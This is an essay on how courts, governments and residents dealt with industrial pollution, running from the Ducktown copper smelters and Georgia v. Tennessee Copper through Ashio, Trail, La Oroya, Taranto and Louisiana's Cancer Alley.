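Georgia's farmers had the same trouble in Tennessee's courts and asked their own state for help. Georgia sued the companies in the US Supreme Court in 1904 but dropped the case when they agreed to stop using open heaps. The smoke continued, and one company built a 325-foot smokestack to disperse it. Georgia sued again in 1905, and its lawyers argued that tall chimneys were carrying the gas farther than ever.

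In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted that the state owned very little of the damaged land and that its own financial loss might be small. Under the Tennessee court's comparison of monetary losses, Georgia may have had a weaker claim than the farmers. But Holmes held that a state has an interest in all the earth and air within its borders, and that the state, not the landowners or the companies, has "the last word" on whether its mountains keep their trees. He reasoned that the states had given up the option of stopping such harm by force when they joined the Union, and that they could go to the Supreme Court instead.

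The Court therefore had less freedom to weigh the harm on each side than it would have had between two private parties. It wouldn't readily make a state accept money instead of clean air. Georgia was entitled to decide whether an injunction would do Georgians more harm than good, and the Court would have to accept a possible disaster for people in Tennessee. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Georgia had proved its case but objected to giving a state a more favorable rule than an individual.

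Having a state as the plaintiff was one way around the balancing test, but farmers could sometimes avoid the test on their own. In Utah, more than 400 of them sued five smelting firms in the Salt Lake Valley. In 1906 a federal court refused to apply Tennessee's balancing test, which it thought depended on that state's statute, and barred the firms from smelting sulfide ore that was more than 10 percent sulfur. Some smelters closed for good, others moved, and only one got the order changed so that it could stay.

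Georgia was slow to use its victory. Its attorney general, John Hart, knew that the Tennessee Copper Company, the larger of the two firms, employed 2,125 men, three-fifths of them from Georgia. In October 1907 he asked the Court to postpone the injunction. When a Georgia judge complained that smoke had killed his sage bush and honeysuckle, Hart sent sarcastic condolences and said this didn't justify putting five thousand people out of work. The next year Georgia's house of representatives voted 97 to 12 against forcing him to act. So Georgia weighed jobs against farms much as the Tennessee court had, and its farmers endured more seasons of smoke.

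### Acid from the smoke

Meanwhile, the companies were learning to turn the gas into sulfuric acid. A plant has to clean the furnace gas, convert the sulfur dioxide chemically and collect the acid in containers it won't corrode. Chemists had known how to do this for more than a century, but doing it with dirty smelter gas on a large scale was much harder. Tennessee Copper began building its plant in 1906 and lined the chambers with 8 million pounds of lead. The plant could make 300 to 400 tons of acid a day and was the largest in the world at the time.

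Fertilizer makers wanted the acid because it turns phosphate rock into a form that plants can absorb, and the South's worn-out cotton land needed a lot of fertilizer. Abatement at Ducktown eventually produced income as well as cleaner air. By 1966 Tennessee's state geologists reported that acid was worth more than copper to the state's copper industry.

It is hard to tell whether Tennessee Copper built its acid plant because of the lawsuit or because it expected a profit. Its later treasurer, the historian Robert Barclay, credited the lawsuit. Company officials also said they had doubted the acid would pay, but Maysilles points out that the size of the plant suggests some confidence.

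The smaller firm, Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron, is a clearer test. Its directors in London refused to authorize an acid plant until the 1907 ruling led them to approve one that would make only ten tons a day. They expected it to lose money, and they reprimanded their general manager for predicting even a moderate profit. The company finished a full-size plant in 1909 and eventually profited from the acid.

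The acid plants reduced the smoke but did not end it. In 1908 Georgia's state chemist calculated that the two companies were still releasing 513 tons of sulfur dioxide a day. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court said the Ducktown company had spent at least $600,000 on its acid works. Possibly a little over 41 percent of the sulfur in its ore now escaped into the air, down from more than 85 percent. But the Court found that the remaining smoke was doing harm.

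Tennessee Copper had by then settled with Georgia. It agreed to pay into a compensation fund every year, to allow inspections and, during the growing season, to run only as many ore furnaces as it needed to keep its acid plant at normal full capacity. The Ducktown company couldn't reach an agreement with the state, so in 1915 the Court issued an injunction against it, eight years after establishing Georgia's right to one. The decree let no more than 45 percent of the ore's sulfur escape and capped emissions at 20 tons of sulfur a day from April 10 to October 1 and 40 tons a day the rest of the year. The plant had released about 30 tons a day in July 1913. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1916), the Court raised the daily limits to 25 and 50 tons.

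The active dispute ended in 1918, and in 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court canceled the earlier orders and dismissed the case (*Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co. et al*). A settlement system kept paying some claims into the 1940s. By then many of the poorer mountain farmers had given up farming, partly because they couldn't compete with larger farms elsewhere. The smoke that the Court allowed still held back plant growth, and much of the basin stayed bare for decades.

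### Ashio: orders to the mine, then the end of a village

The Ashio copper mine, in the mountains north of Tokyo, harmed its neighbors mainly by polluting the water. Copper and other waste from the mine washed into the Watarase River, and floods in 1890 and 1896 spread it over farmland downstream. Logging and smelter smoke also stripped the hills around the mine, which made floods worse. The owner, Furukawa Ichibei, had bought the failing mine in 1877 and turned it into Japan's largest copper producer. Copper was one of the country's main exports, and the government wanted the foreign currency.

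In 1891 Tanaka Shozo, a member of parliament from the area, began questioning the government about the pollution on the farmers' behalf. Furukawa had adopted the son of Mutsu Munemitsu, the minister responsible for mines. Over the next few years many farmers took small payments from the company in return for promising not to complain again, as the fishermen of Minamata would in 1926.

In March 1897 thousands of farmers set out for Tokyo to protest. The government appointed a commission, and in May it ordered Furukawa to carry out 37 measures, including settling ponds, filter beds and equipment to remove sulfur from the smoke. It set short deadlines and threatened to stop work at the mine if he missed them. He met them, at a cost of about a million yen. The orders show that farmers could get a government to impose real costs on an important company without a court judgment. But the measures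 didn't solve the problem. The equipment for removing sulfur hardly worked, and the people of Matsugi, a village near the smelter, left a few years later because of the smoke.

In February 1900 police attacked farmers who were marching to Tokyo again, and prosecutors charged dozens of them. Tanaka gave up his seat in parliament and in December 1901 tried to hand a petition to the emperor in the street. A second commission then recommended building a large flood-control basin on the lower river, on land that included the village of Yanaka. The authorities bought out most of the villagers, abolished the village in 1906 and demolished the last sixteen occupied houses in 1907. The home minister at the time, Hara Takashi, had recently been an executive of Furukawa's company.

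The basin kept the mine open by removing people who lived downstream, though officials could defend it as flood control and it did hold back some contaminated water. Tanaka had moved to Yanaka to resist, and he stayed in the area until he died in 1913. Ashio had no effective way to recover sulfur from its smoke until the 1950s, when it adopted a new smelting process that also produced sulfuric acid.

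### Trail: when a national government took up the claim

A lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border, sent smoke down the Columbia River valley onto farms and forests in Washington State. By 1930 the smelter was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulfur a day, at least ten times as much as the Ducktown company released in July 1913.

The Washington farmers had little hope of stopping the smoke from Trail themselves. Courts in British Columbia would probably have refused to hear a claim about damage to land in another country, and human rights courts that might take such a case didn't yet exist. The smelter company offered to pay for damage, but Washington's restrictions on foreign landowners kept it from buying the land or a permanent right to pollute it. The farmers organized, and the US government took up their complaint with Canada.

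In 1931 a joint commission of the United States and Canada recommended a payment of $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932. The farmers thought this was too little, and the United States rejected the commission's report. The two governments agreed in 1935 that Canada would pay the $350,000 and an arbitration tribunal would decide about later damage. The United States asked the tribunal for about $2 million. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, with $62,000 for cleared farmland and $16,000 for timberland. It rejected claims for lost business in the nearby town and for livestock, because the evidence was too weak or the losses were too indirect.

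The tribunal's final decision, in 1941, awarded no further damages but permanently limited how much sulfur the smelter could release in an hour, depending on the season, the wind and how well the air was mixing. If a monitor between the smelter and the border read 0.3 parts per million or more for forty minutes during the growing season, while the wind was unfavorable, the smelter had to cut its sulfur output by four tons an hour or, in the worst conditions, stop releasing sulfur. Canada would also owe compensation for any damage despite the limits.

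The tribunal held that a country may not let its territory be used so that fumes cause serious injury in another country, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It drew on cases between American states, and Maysilles writes that the Georgia case influenced both the law and the technology at Trail. The smelter had begun recovering sulfur for fertilizer around 1930, before the tribunal existed. As at Ducktown, a powerful complainant appeared at about the same time as a way to make a useful product from the smoke.

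### Telling power from cheap abatement

| Complainant | What they obtained | Could the smelter recover its sulfur? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers in Tennessee, 1904 | Damages but no injunction | Not yet on a large scale |
| Farmers in Utah, 1906 | An injunction that closed or moved most of the smelters | Not well enough for most of them |
| Georgia, 1907 | A right to an injunction, which it used mainly as a threat | Plants were under construction or soon to be |
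| Farmers below Ashio, 1897 | Government orders, followed by the removal of a village | No |
| The US government, for farmers in Washington, 1938 and 1941 | $78,000 and permanent limits on emissions | Yes |

The complainant's power may have mattered less than the contrast between 1904 and 1907 suggests. By 1907 pyritic smelting was in use and Tennessee Copper's acid plant was under construction, so the Court could order the companies to control the smoke without necessarily closing them. Georgia also complained of damage across five counties, while the Tennessee court considered only a few farms. The Tennessee farmers might have got more if they had sued three years later, though the failure of the 1910 suit is evidence against this.

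The London directors' behavior is the best evidence that power mattered. Under Tennessee law they had paid damages without building an acid plant, but they changed their minds within weeks of Georgia's victory. Cheap abatement mattered too, and the best evidence for that is Hart's behavior. He had a ruling that could have closed the smelters, but he wouldn't use it while acid plants offered an alternative. If recovering the sulfur had been impossible, he would have had to choose between the farmers and several thousand jobs, and his letters suggest he might well have chosen the jobs. In Utah, where most smelters had no affordable remedy, the farmers' victory eliminated thousands of jobs in the valley and turned some local opinion against them.

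Ashio suggests what can happen when a government has the power to close a polluter but needs its output. The state made Furukawa spend heavily on pollution controls, and when that wasn't enough, it moved the residents and kept the mine open. Better technology might not have saved Yanaka, since the river was already full of waste from earlier years.

A right to damages wasn't always enough to stop pollution, since the smoke at Ducktown continued even though courts enforced that right. Nor did residents always need a government as an ally, since the Utah farmers won an injunction without one. But we can't estimate the odds of winning from these cases, because well-known lawsuits aren't a random sample of polluted places. Governments may also prefer disputes they think they can win. Georgia dropped its first suit when a new process seemed likely to solve the problem, and the United States took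 up the Trail complaint against a company in a friendly country.

The cost of abatement was uncertain when the courts had to decide. The Ducktown company spent at least $600,000 on equipment that its directors had thought would lose money, and it later made a profit from the acid the equipment produced. A court weighing that sum against farms worth less than $1,000 would have had no reason to order the equipment.

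## Towns that depended on the polluting plant: La Oroya and Taranto

Georgia's attorney general hesitated to close the Ducktown smelters because he was weighing some people's crops against other people's wages. In La Oroya, a smelter town in the Peruvian Andes, and Taranto, a steel city in southern Italy, the same households often got both the wages and the pollution. Residents of both towns won in high courts, but the plants kept polluting. A contractor began shutting down Taranto's blast furnaces under a court order only in November 2026. Both plants needed workers, which gave the workers leverage, but many of them used it to keep the plants open.

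### Lead in La Oroya

La Oroya has about 33,000 inhabitants. An American company opened the town's smelter in 1922 to treat copper ore, and its operators later added lead, zinc and other metals. Peru nationalized it in 1974 and sold it in 1997 to Doe Run Peru, an affiliate of the US-based Renco Group. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Inhabitants of La Oroya v. Peru* (2023) recounts the smelter's history. The case concerns 80 residents, who appear under pseudonyms because of the pressure on activists in the town.

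A government environmental council attributed 99 percent of the town's air pollutants to the smelter. The Peruvian health ministry's *Blood Lead Study on a Selected Group of the Population*, carried out in November 1999, found 17.5 times as much lead in the air as the American standard allowed. Residents' blood lead levels were more than three times the World Health Organization's limit. In early 2005 the ministry tested 788 children under six in La Oroya Antigua, the old quarter near the lead smelter, and 99.9 percent of them, apparently all but one, were over the limit.

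The limit at the time was 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, according to Mines and Communities. Miguel Angel Curi, a dental technician in the old quarter, had a toddler whose blood lead level was 35.6. Lead can permanently impair a child's intellectual development.

Doe Run had also measured lead in the townspeople's blood in 2000 and 2001, so neither the company nor the government could claim not to know about it. Even so, Peru told the Inter-American Court two decades later that the residents' symptoms had no causal link to heavy metals. Nearly every child tested had too much lead, which was reason enough to act on the source, even though it is often hard to prove that lead caused one person's headaches.

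### The acid plants that were always a few years away

In 1996 the state company that ran the smelter drew up a ten-year cleanup program, which the energy and mines ministry approved in January 1997. Doe Run took over most of the program when it bought the smelter. By 2002 the budget had grown from $129 million to $174 million, including $108 million for plants to turn sulfur dioxide into sulfuric acid, as the Ducktown companies had done about ninety years earlier.

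By 2004 Doe Run had finished or nearly finished five of the nine projects, including slag handling and a monitoring station, but these five made up only about 9 percent of the budget. The acid plants were 7.4 percent complete, and industrial wastewater treatment was 35 percent complete. The company had done the cheap work promptly and put off the expensive work, as the theory about abatement costs would predict.

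In December 2005 Doe Run asked for more time. It blamed a poor metals market in 2002 and 2003 and proposed to finish three acid plants in stages by 2010. The ministry gave it until October 2009. In June 2009 the company halted the smelter because of financial problems and asked for another thirty months. That September, Peru passed a law granting a second extension. The program expired in 2010 with the acid plant and changes to the copper works still unfinished.

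The penalties help explain why the deadline kept moving. Under the original rules, a company that ignored its program faced temporary closures and fines that were trivial compared with the cost of an acid plant. In serious cases, the ministry could close the company's plant for good. Closure would have hurt Doe Run, but it would also have stopped the town's wages, so many residents didn't want the ministry to carry out its only strong threat.

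### The residents who wanted the plants open

In 2002 some residents formed a group called the Health Movement of La Oroya. In March 2004 its members held a sit-in to oppose an extension. Smelter workers broke it up and, with other residents, burned the group's banners. In 2006 officials planning emergency measures against lead said Doe Run's defenders had threatened to throw them into the Mantaro River. Curi, the dental technician, said some neighbors avoided his business after he became an activist. In 2012 one of the residents in the court case reported that threats had forced her to take refuge in Lima.

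The 2009 shutdown set off much larger protests by workers. They struck for 93 days and blocked the main highway, and the blockade ended with four workers injured and ten under arrest. The smelter was already idle, so the strike couldn't reduce Doe Run's output and instead put pressure on the government. Workers also asked the national ombudsman to help make the cleanup program "more flexible". The second extension followed, though it is unclear how much the protests contributed to it.

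These protesters had a serious case. The smelter's present operator calls it the main source of La Oroya's economic development, and there was no comparable employer. Families couldn't easily leave either. Curi said there were no buyers for houses in the old quarter. A worker who lost his job could also lose the value of his home, and his children would still have lead in their blood.

Closing the smelter would not have removed the lead already in the ground. An evaluation in 2010 found that lead and arsenic persisted in people and their surroundings after the shutdown, and attributed this to decades of accumulation. Another study estimated that the smelter had contaminated about 2,300 square kilometers of soil. Residents also had reason to doubt that the state would clean up once the company had gone. In 2011 and 2013, government inspectors found high concentrations of arsenic in groundwater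 beside two arsenic dumps that a state company was cleaning up. If the smelter kept running, it could in principle earn the money for an acid plant.

The workers were also right to worry about being paid. *Doe Run Perú* (Grandez, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, about 3,500 of them were still waiting for money from Doe Run's liquidation. Some of it is supposed to come from a $19.4 million trust fund named after the cleanup program. A storage company was claiming $14.5 million from Doe Run, and consultants warned that a court might freeze the fund while it considered the claim.

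The plant's defenders in Taranto also had a lot to lose. The steelworks employs about 8,000 people directly, and contractors depend on it too. When the courts confirmed the shutdown in September 2026, the union leader Daniela Fumarola said that Italy couldn't do without producing "green steel", which is made with much lower carbon emissions. If a new owner had replaced the blast furnaces with cleaner ones, the city might have got rid of most of the smoke without losing the jobs.

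The weakness in this argument is that people in La Oroya had already waited years for a working plant to pay for its own cleanup, and it had not done so. Doe Run ran the smelter for twelve years under a program that required acid plants, and it never finished them. The children in the 2005 survey had also never agreed to give up their health for anyone's wages. Still, a parent with no other income might understandably have asked for one more extension each time.

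### Two victories on paper

In December 2002, six residents sued the health ministry. Peru's Constitutional Court ruled largely in their favor on May 12, 2006. It gave the ministry thirty days to set up emergency care for people with lead poisoning, work toward a plan for cleaner air, declare a state of alert and begin regular monitoring. None of its orders required Doe Run to reduce emissions. Seventeen days after the ruling, the energy and mines ministry gave the company its first extension.

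The alert system didn't start until August 2008. The health authorities calculated that they would have declared 21 alerts in October and November 2006 alone if the alert plan had been ready. Peru completed the air study, wrote the action plan, enrolled residents in public health insurance and improved a maternity unit. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that these measures never amounted to the emergency care the judges had ordered, and that the air still failed national and international standards as late as 2022.

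The shutdown improved the air more than the ruling had. The 2010 evaluation found that stopping the smelter had cut emissions and that levels of toxic metals in residents had fallen, except for cadmium. Some of the improvement was temporary. The ministry let the zinc and lead works restart in 2012, and sulfur dioxide exceeded the national daily standard on at least five days between December 2016 and February 2017.

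Residents had meanwhile petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in 2006, but the Commission took nearly fifteen years to send the case to the Inter-American Court. By the time the Court ruled against Peru on November 27, 2023, six of the 80 residents in the case had died. The Court published its decision in late March 2024. *Green Reparations at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-León-Acevedo, 2024) notes that this was the Court's first environmental reparations case about the inhabitants of a city, since the earlier ones had all concerned Indigenous communities. AIDA, which helped represent the residents, says in *La Oroya v. Peru* that the judgment opens a path to justice for people in "so-called 'Sacrifice Zones'".

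The orders are much broader than those of 2006. Peru must give the victims free medical treatment, investigate the threats against activists and start cleaning up the air, soil and water within 18 months. It has two years to revise its air standards to meet health requirements. It must also make the smelter operate to international environmental standards, though the Court didn't order the smelter to close. One order directly addresses dependence on the smelter by requiring a plan within a year to resettle residents who want to move to another city.

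If these periods ran from publication, the last ended in March 2026. It is unclear how far Peru has complied, but its record is discouraging. GNHRE's *Landmark Court Decision on Right to a Healthy Environment*, from a network of environmental and human rights scholars, says Peru never fully carried out either the 2006 ruling or the protective measures the Commission later requested. The Court can't force Peru to comply this time either. It can report Peru to the Organization of American States, which can apply political pressure, according to Inside Climate News' *International Court Issues First-Ever Decision Enforcing the Right to a Healthy Environment*.

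### Taranto: a seizure that the government undid

Taranto's steelworks, long known as Ilva, was once the largest in Europe. It overlooks the residential district of Tamburi. Most of the dispute concerns the plant's "hot area", where workers bake coal into coke, prepare the ore and turn it into iron in blast furnaces.

In 2012 epidemiologists working for a criminal court attributed 386 deaths in Taranto over thirteen years, or about 30 a year, to industrial emissions. They had compared the city's districts and adjusted for poverty. The following year the company's government-appointed commissioner submitted a document attributing the city's cancers to tobacco and alcohol. Smoking is a poor explanation for the hundreds of hospital admissions of children with breathing problems that the same experts linked to the emissions, though it is a fair objection to the estimate of deaths, since adjusting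 for poverty removes only part of its effect.

That July a judge, Patrizia Todisco, ordered the hot area seized. Thousands of steelworkers protested, but a group of workers and residents disrupted a union rally because they rejected the idea that the city had to choose between work and health. In December the government issued a decree that let plants of strategic national interest keep operating for up to 36 months even if a court had seized them. Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2013, reasoning that no constitutional right, including the right to health, automatically overrides all the others.

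In April 2013 Taranto held an advisory referendum on closing all or part of the steelworks. Just under 20 percent of eligible voters took part, well short of the required 50 percent, and most of them voted for closure. The low turnout doesn't prove that the city wanted the plant open. Supporters of the plant could defeat the proposal by staying home, but opponents may also have stayed home because they doubted that an advisory vote could close a plant the government had just rescued.

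The European Court of Human Rights ruled for about 160 residents in January 2019. It found that Italy had failed to protect them from the pollution and had given them no effective way to demand a cleanup. It called the cleanup urgent but left the method to Italy, and it awarded the residents their legal costs but no damages.

Taranto's air probably improved in these years. Under the environmental plan that followed the seizure, the operators put roofs over the heaps of ore and coal, which had been blowing dust into Tamburi. So Todisco's order may have reduced pollution somewhat even though the government overrode it. But output also fell from more than 8 million tonnes of steel in 2012 to about 2 million in 2024, largely because the business was failing, and that drop would normally have reduced pollution whatever the courts decided.

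A June 2024 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice was more specific. A Milan court had asked for guidance in a suit by Taranto residents, and the EU court answered that authorities must consider a plant's effects on health when they grant or review its permit. If the plant poses a serious and significant danger to health or the environment, they must suspend its operation and can't keep extending its deadlines. Such a rule would have prohibited much of what Peru did in La Oroya.

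### The order that shut the furnaces

On July 27, 2026, Milan's Court of Appeal gave the operators 90 days to stop the hot area. The court partly accepted a complaint by citizens and reversed a lower court's decision, citing the plant's persistent deterioration, according to Domani's *Ex Ilva, la Corte d’appello di Milano*. Il Giornale's *Ex Ilva, i giudici confermano il blocco dell’area a caldo* (2026) reports that the stop was to last until the company had removed all the asbestos still in the plant.

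The company, by then called Acciaierie d'Italia and run by government-appointed administrators, asked the court to suspend the order. The judges refused in September. *Ex Ilva, confermato il blocco dell'area a caldo* (Pace, 2026) quotes them as holding that citizens' right to health must prevail when it conflicts with a firm's right to do business. The Constitutional Court had reasoned very differently in 2013. The judges in Milan refused again in October (Sky TG24, *Ex Ilva, la Corte di Milano conferma il blocco degli altoforni*, 2026). Within days, the steelworkers were planning a strike over the threat to thousands of jobs (Euronews, *Ex-Ilva steelworkers to strike as shutdown threatens thousands of jobs*, 2026).

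The cabinet approved another decree on October 13. The government described it as urgent support for the plant's workers and suppliers and for reviving local industry (Haas, 2026, *Italian decree buys Taranto additional time*). Unlike the 2012 decree, it didn't keep the furnaces running. The company had idled them by the end of October while it waited for a ruling from the Court of Cassation, Italy's top court of appeal.

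On October 29, Italy's top court upheld the shutdown and called the Milan ruling "correct and reasonable", according to Reuters' *Italy’s top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks* (2026). The judges also rejected the idea that saving jobs could justify dangerous working conditions (Williams, *Former Ilva, the Supreme Court confirms the stop to the hot area*, 2026). Asbestos threatens a plant's workers at least as much as its neighbors. On November 3, the company told unions that a contractor had begun switching off the blast furnaces, according to EUROMETAL's *Acciaierie d’Italia begins shutdown of blast furnaces at Italy’s largest steel plant* (2026).

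The closure is formally a suspension, because it ends when the asbestos is gone, though EUROMETAL's *Italy’s Supreme Court orders permanent closure of Acciaierie d’Italia (ADI)* (2026) describes it as permanent. It may still prove permanent in practice, because blast furnaces are built to run continuously for years and restarting a cold one is expensive. The company had warned that closing the furnaces could end the whole plant.

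The ruling also made the steelworks harder to sell. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal had taken over in 2018, but by early 2024 the government had put the business back under special administration. In late October 2026, India's Jindal Steel International was the leading bidder, while a group of Italian steelmakers mainly wanted parts of the business. The government had moved the deadline for binding bids to November 9 so that bidders could study the court case.

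### What changed in the air

| Event | What changed in law | What happened to the pollution |
|---|---|---|
| La Oroya, 2006: Constitutional Court ruling | The health ministry owed residents care, alerts and an air plan | The smelter got more time to build its acid plants |
| La Oroya, 2009: Doe Run's financial failure | Another extension | The smelter stopped and most metals in residents' bodies fell |
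| La Oroya, 2023: Inter-American Court judgment | Peru had to clean up, treat victims and control the smelter | No clear effect so far |
| Taranto, 2012: seizure of the hot area | A decree overrode it within months | Production continued, with some later dust controls |
| Taranto, 2019: European Court of Human Rights judgment | Italy had violated residents' rights | No clear effect |
| Taranto, 2024: EU Court of Justice ruling | Serious danger to health required suspension | No immediate effect, but it strengthened the residents' case |
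| Taranto, 2026: Milan order | The hot area had to stop by a fixed date | The blast furnaces began shutting down |

The most useful comparison is between the 2012 and 2026 orders in Taranto, because judges tried to stop the same part of the same plant and only the second order succeeded. The law had changed in between, since an Italian decree can't override EU law, and Italy had amended its constitution in 2022 to say that private business must not harm health or the environment. But the plant had also become much less valuable. It made about a quarter as much steel as in 2012, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said the government had committed around 5 billion euros to it since she took office in 2022, or more than 600,000 euros for each direct employee.

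We can't separate these explanations with a single plant. Perhaps the government would have found a way around the 2026 order if the steelworks had still been making 8 million tonnes a year. Still, the order seems to have mattered more than any court did at Minamata, where Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde because the process was obsolete. Meloni's government wanted to keep producing steel in Taranto, and at least one large company was interested in buying the plant. Without the order, the furnaces would probably have run for some years longer.

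The other judgments mostly told a government to protect people and left it to decide how. Those governments also wanted the plants to keep running, and they could comply with the easier parts, such as writing a plan or improving a clinic, without changing production. The Milan order applied to the plant itself and set a date, which made it much harder to satisfy with paperwork. But the 2012 seizure also applied directly to the plant, so a precise order isn't enough if the government can legislate around it.

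Being needed gave the workers more influence over governments than over the owners' pollution. In Peru they could block a highway, and in Italy they could strike and count on ministers to find money. They usually asked for the plant to stay open, because they needed its wages more urgently than clean air. Residents who didn't depend on those wages were less able to cause disruption and had to rely on courts. The theory that people are safer when somebody needs them therefore does a poor job of explaining whose health was protected here, though it better explains who got financial help.

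In January 2022 Doe Run's creditors agreed to hand the La Oroya smelter to its workers in payment of what the company owed them, and the workers restarted it in October 2023. In theory, owners who live beside a smelter have more reason than shareholders in New York to consider the damage from its smoke. But the workers' unpaid wages are also tied up in it. A month before the restart, their company issued a press release accusing "anti-mining" residents of opposing the smelter's return and urging the town to "close ranks" and expel them.

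## Louisiana's petrochemical corridor: existing plants and proposed ones

In La Oroya and Taranto, many of the people who breathed the smoke also depended on the plant for wages. That seems less common along the Mississippi River between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, where more than 200 petrochemical plants and related businesses occupy an 85-mile stretch that residents call Cancer Alley. The plants operate under the same state laws and mostly deal with the same state regulator, so disputes there are easier to compare than those over a Peruvian smelter and an Italian steelworks. The disputes concerned both existing and proposed plants.

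### Who lives beside the plants

After the Civil War, formerly enslaved families received small homesteads beside the river plantations. Companies later bought many of the plantations for their plants, and descendants of those families often still live next door. *Industrial Pollution and Health in Louisiana* (Simon, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found that Black and poorer residents generally lived with more industrial pollution. In Baton Rouge in 1996, the racial difference remained after researchers adjusted for income and education.

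Kimberly Terrell and Gianna St. Julien, of Tulane University's environmental law clinic, compared industrial emissions across Louisiana census tracts from 2019 to 2021. According to the review, communities of color had 7 to 21 times the emissions of mostly white ones. Emissions aren't the same as exposure, since pollution from a tall stack can travel well past the plant's neighbors, but differences that large probably mean that exposure differs too.

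The plants probably came to communities that were already there, rather than poor families moving toward the plants for cheap housing. In Ascension and St. James parishes (Louisiana's parishes are its counties), every cemetery within two miles of an industrial facility was a Black cemetery. Families who moved for cheaper housing would not have brought their cemeteries with them.

### How regulators calculate a cancer risk

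Much of the argument over the corridor concerns estimated cancer risks rather than counted cases. Companies report how much of each chemical they release, and the EPA uses models to estimate the resulting concentrations in the air. The agency then multiplies each concentration by a "unit risk estimate", a measure of how strongly the chemical causes cancer. It typically assumes that a person breathes the air for 70 years (EPA 2019). A risk of 100 in a million means that if a million people breathed the air for that long, about 100 of them would get cancer because of the chemical.

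Ethylene oxide, a gas used to make other chemicals and to sterilize medical equipment, accounts for about 68 percent of the health hazard from industrial air emissions in the region, by the EPA's scoring. Robinson, Tehrani and colleagues (2024), in *Ethylene Oxide in Southeastern Louisiana’s Petrochemical Corridor*, measured it in February 2023 from a van driven repeatedly along a route past the plants. They compared their averages for 13 census tracts with the EPA's estimates for 2019.

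The agency's risk limit of 100 in a million corresponds to 10.9 parts per trillion of ethylene oxide. The median tract in the van's measurements had 22.7 parts per trillion, which implies a risk of about 208 in a million (22.7 ÷ 10.9 × 100).

| | EPA model | Measured from the van |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the median tract (parts per trillion) | 2.5 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime risk at that concentration | 23 in a million | 208 in a million |
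| Extra cancers if 10,000 people breathed it for 70 years | 0.2 | 2 |
| Tracts above 100 in a million | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The van measured about nine times as much gas as the model predicted, even though it should have measured less, because reported emissions had fallen by almost a third between 2019 and 2022. The measurements were taken on roads during one winter month, so they may not represent concentrations in people's yards over a year.

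The nearest plant may not always have been responsible. In places more than a kilometer from any listed facility, the average concentration was still 22.1 parts per trillion, close to the median for the tracts. Gas from the plants may spread widely, since Robinson and colleagues traced plumes as far as 11 kilometers, or some of the measured gas may belong to a general background that the EPA's estimates leave out. The highest readings did cluster around known emitters. Industry groups also dispute the unit risk estimate, but changing it would affect both columns of the table equally.

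### Why the cancer registry doesn't settle the argument

Louisiana law requires a state registry to record cancers among residents. Defenders of the industry often cite it to point out that cancer rates in the corridor as a whole are about the same as in the rest of the state or lower. St. Mary Now's *Tumor registry publishes cancer statistics* describes a registry report in which rates were significantly high in some tracts of the seven main corridor parishes and significantly low in others. The highest rates in the state were outside those parishes, at an army base and in New Orleans.

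But a cancer registry could easily miss the risks that concern regulators. Roughly four in ten Americans get cancer at some point, so a town of 10,000 would expect about 4,000 cases over its residents' lifetimes. Chance alone would commonly move that total up or down by 50 or so. The measured level of ethylene oxide would add two cases. Even a risk of 1,000 in a million, ten times the EPA's limit, would add only ten.

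Cancer can also take decades to appear, and by then people may have moved away. The Louisiana Tumor Registry says it can't publish rates for a tract with few people or few cases. For 2013 to 2022, a tract's yearly populations have to add up to more than 20,000, an average of more than 2,000 residents. The people living beside a plant may be too few to have a published rate of their own, or they may share a tract with people several miles away.

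So a normal cancer rate is weak evidence that the air is safe, and residents can't infer much from a high rate in one tract either. When the registry first released tract-level figures, WWL-TV found that residents took them as evidence that pollution was making people sick, while the owner of a local chemical plant said the same figures supported its claim of safety. The state's top health official wanted more analysis, which was reasonable, but any analysis of such small numbers would be unlikely to find two cases in 4,000.

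*Toxic Air Pollution is Linked to Higher Cancer Rates among Impoverished Communities* (Terrell and St. Julien, 2021) found that, across Louisiana, cancer was more common where the air was more toxic, but only among poor neighborhoods. Smoking and obesity didn't explain the pattern. WRKF (2022) reported that poor neighborhoods with high pollution had 502 cancer cases per 100,000 people a year, compared with a state average of 480.3, and that pollution in these neighborhoods accounted for about 85 cases a year.

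This gap is too big for the EPA's method to explain. A difference of 21.7 cases per 100,000 a year adds up to about 15,000 per million over 70 years, some seventy times the risk from the measured ethylene oxide. Adding the other chemicals would close little of the gap, since ethylene oxide already accounts for about two-thirds of the hazard. So either the official risk figures are far too low, or something else, such as poor medical care or exposure at work, causes most of the excess. I suspect poverty explains a good part of it.

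Studies of people living closer to the plants also have inconsistent results. In a survey around the chloroprene plant at Reserve, residents within 1.5 kilometers reported more cancer than expected, while those slightly farther away did not. A study of lung cancer found no significant increase within half a mile of industrial sites. Researchers employed by Shell found that white residents of the corridor died at lower rates than white Louisianans in general, but they did not adjust for other differences between the groups. The law clinic that employed Terrell and St. Julien represents residents against polluters, so neither side's research is entirely disinterested.

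Studies of births don't have to wait decades for cancers to develop. Simon and colleagues describe one in which the most polluted tracts had a 36 percent higher risk of low birthweight and a 25 percent higher risk of premature birth than the least polluted. These results seem a better basis for concern than any one town's cancer rate, though poverty also affects births.

### Diamond: leaving Norco

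Diamond was a Black neighborhood of four streets in Norco, between a Shell chemical plant and an oil refinery. In 1973 a leaking Shell pipeline exploded and killed two residents. An explosion at the refinery in 1988 killed seven workers and damaged houses. Some residents sued to make Shell relocate them, but a jury sided with the company in 1997.

Margie Richard, a teacher who had grown up there, led the relocation campaign. Starting in the late 1990s, residents took their own air samples with cheap devices made from plastic buckets, and outside activists helped them publicize the results. Richard confronted Shell officials at an international climate meeting in the Netherlands, then the company's home country. In 2000 Shell offered to buy the two streets nearest its chemical plant. That would have divided families and left the other half of the neighborhood nearly empty, and residents kept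 campaigning. In June 2002 Shell agreed to buy homes on all four streets.

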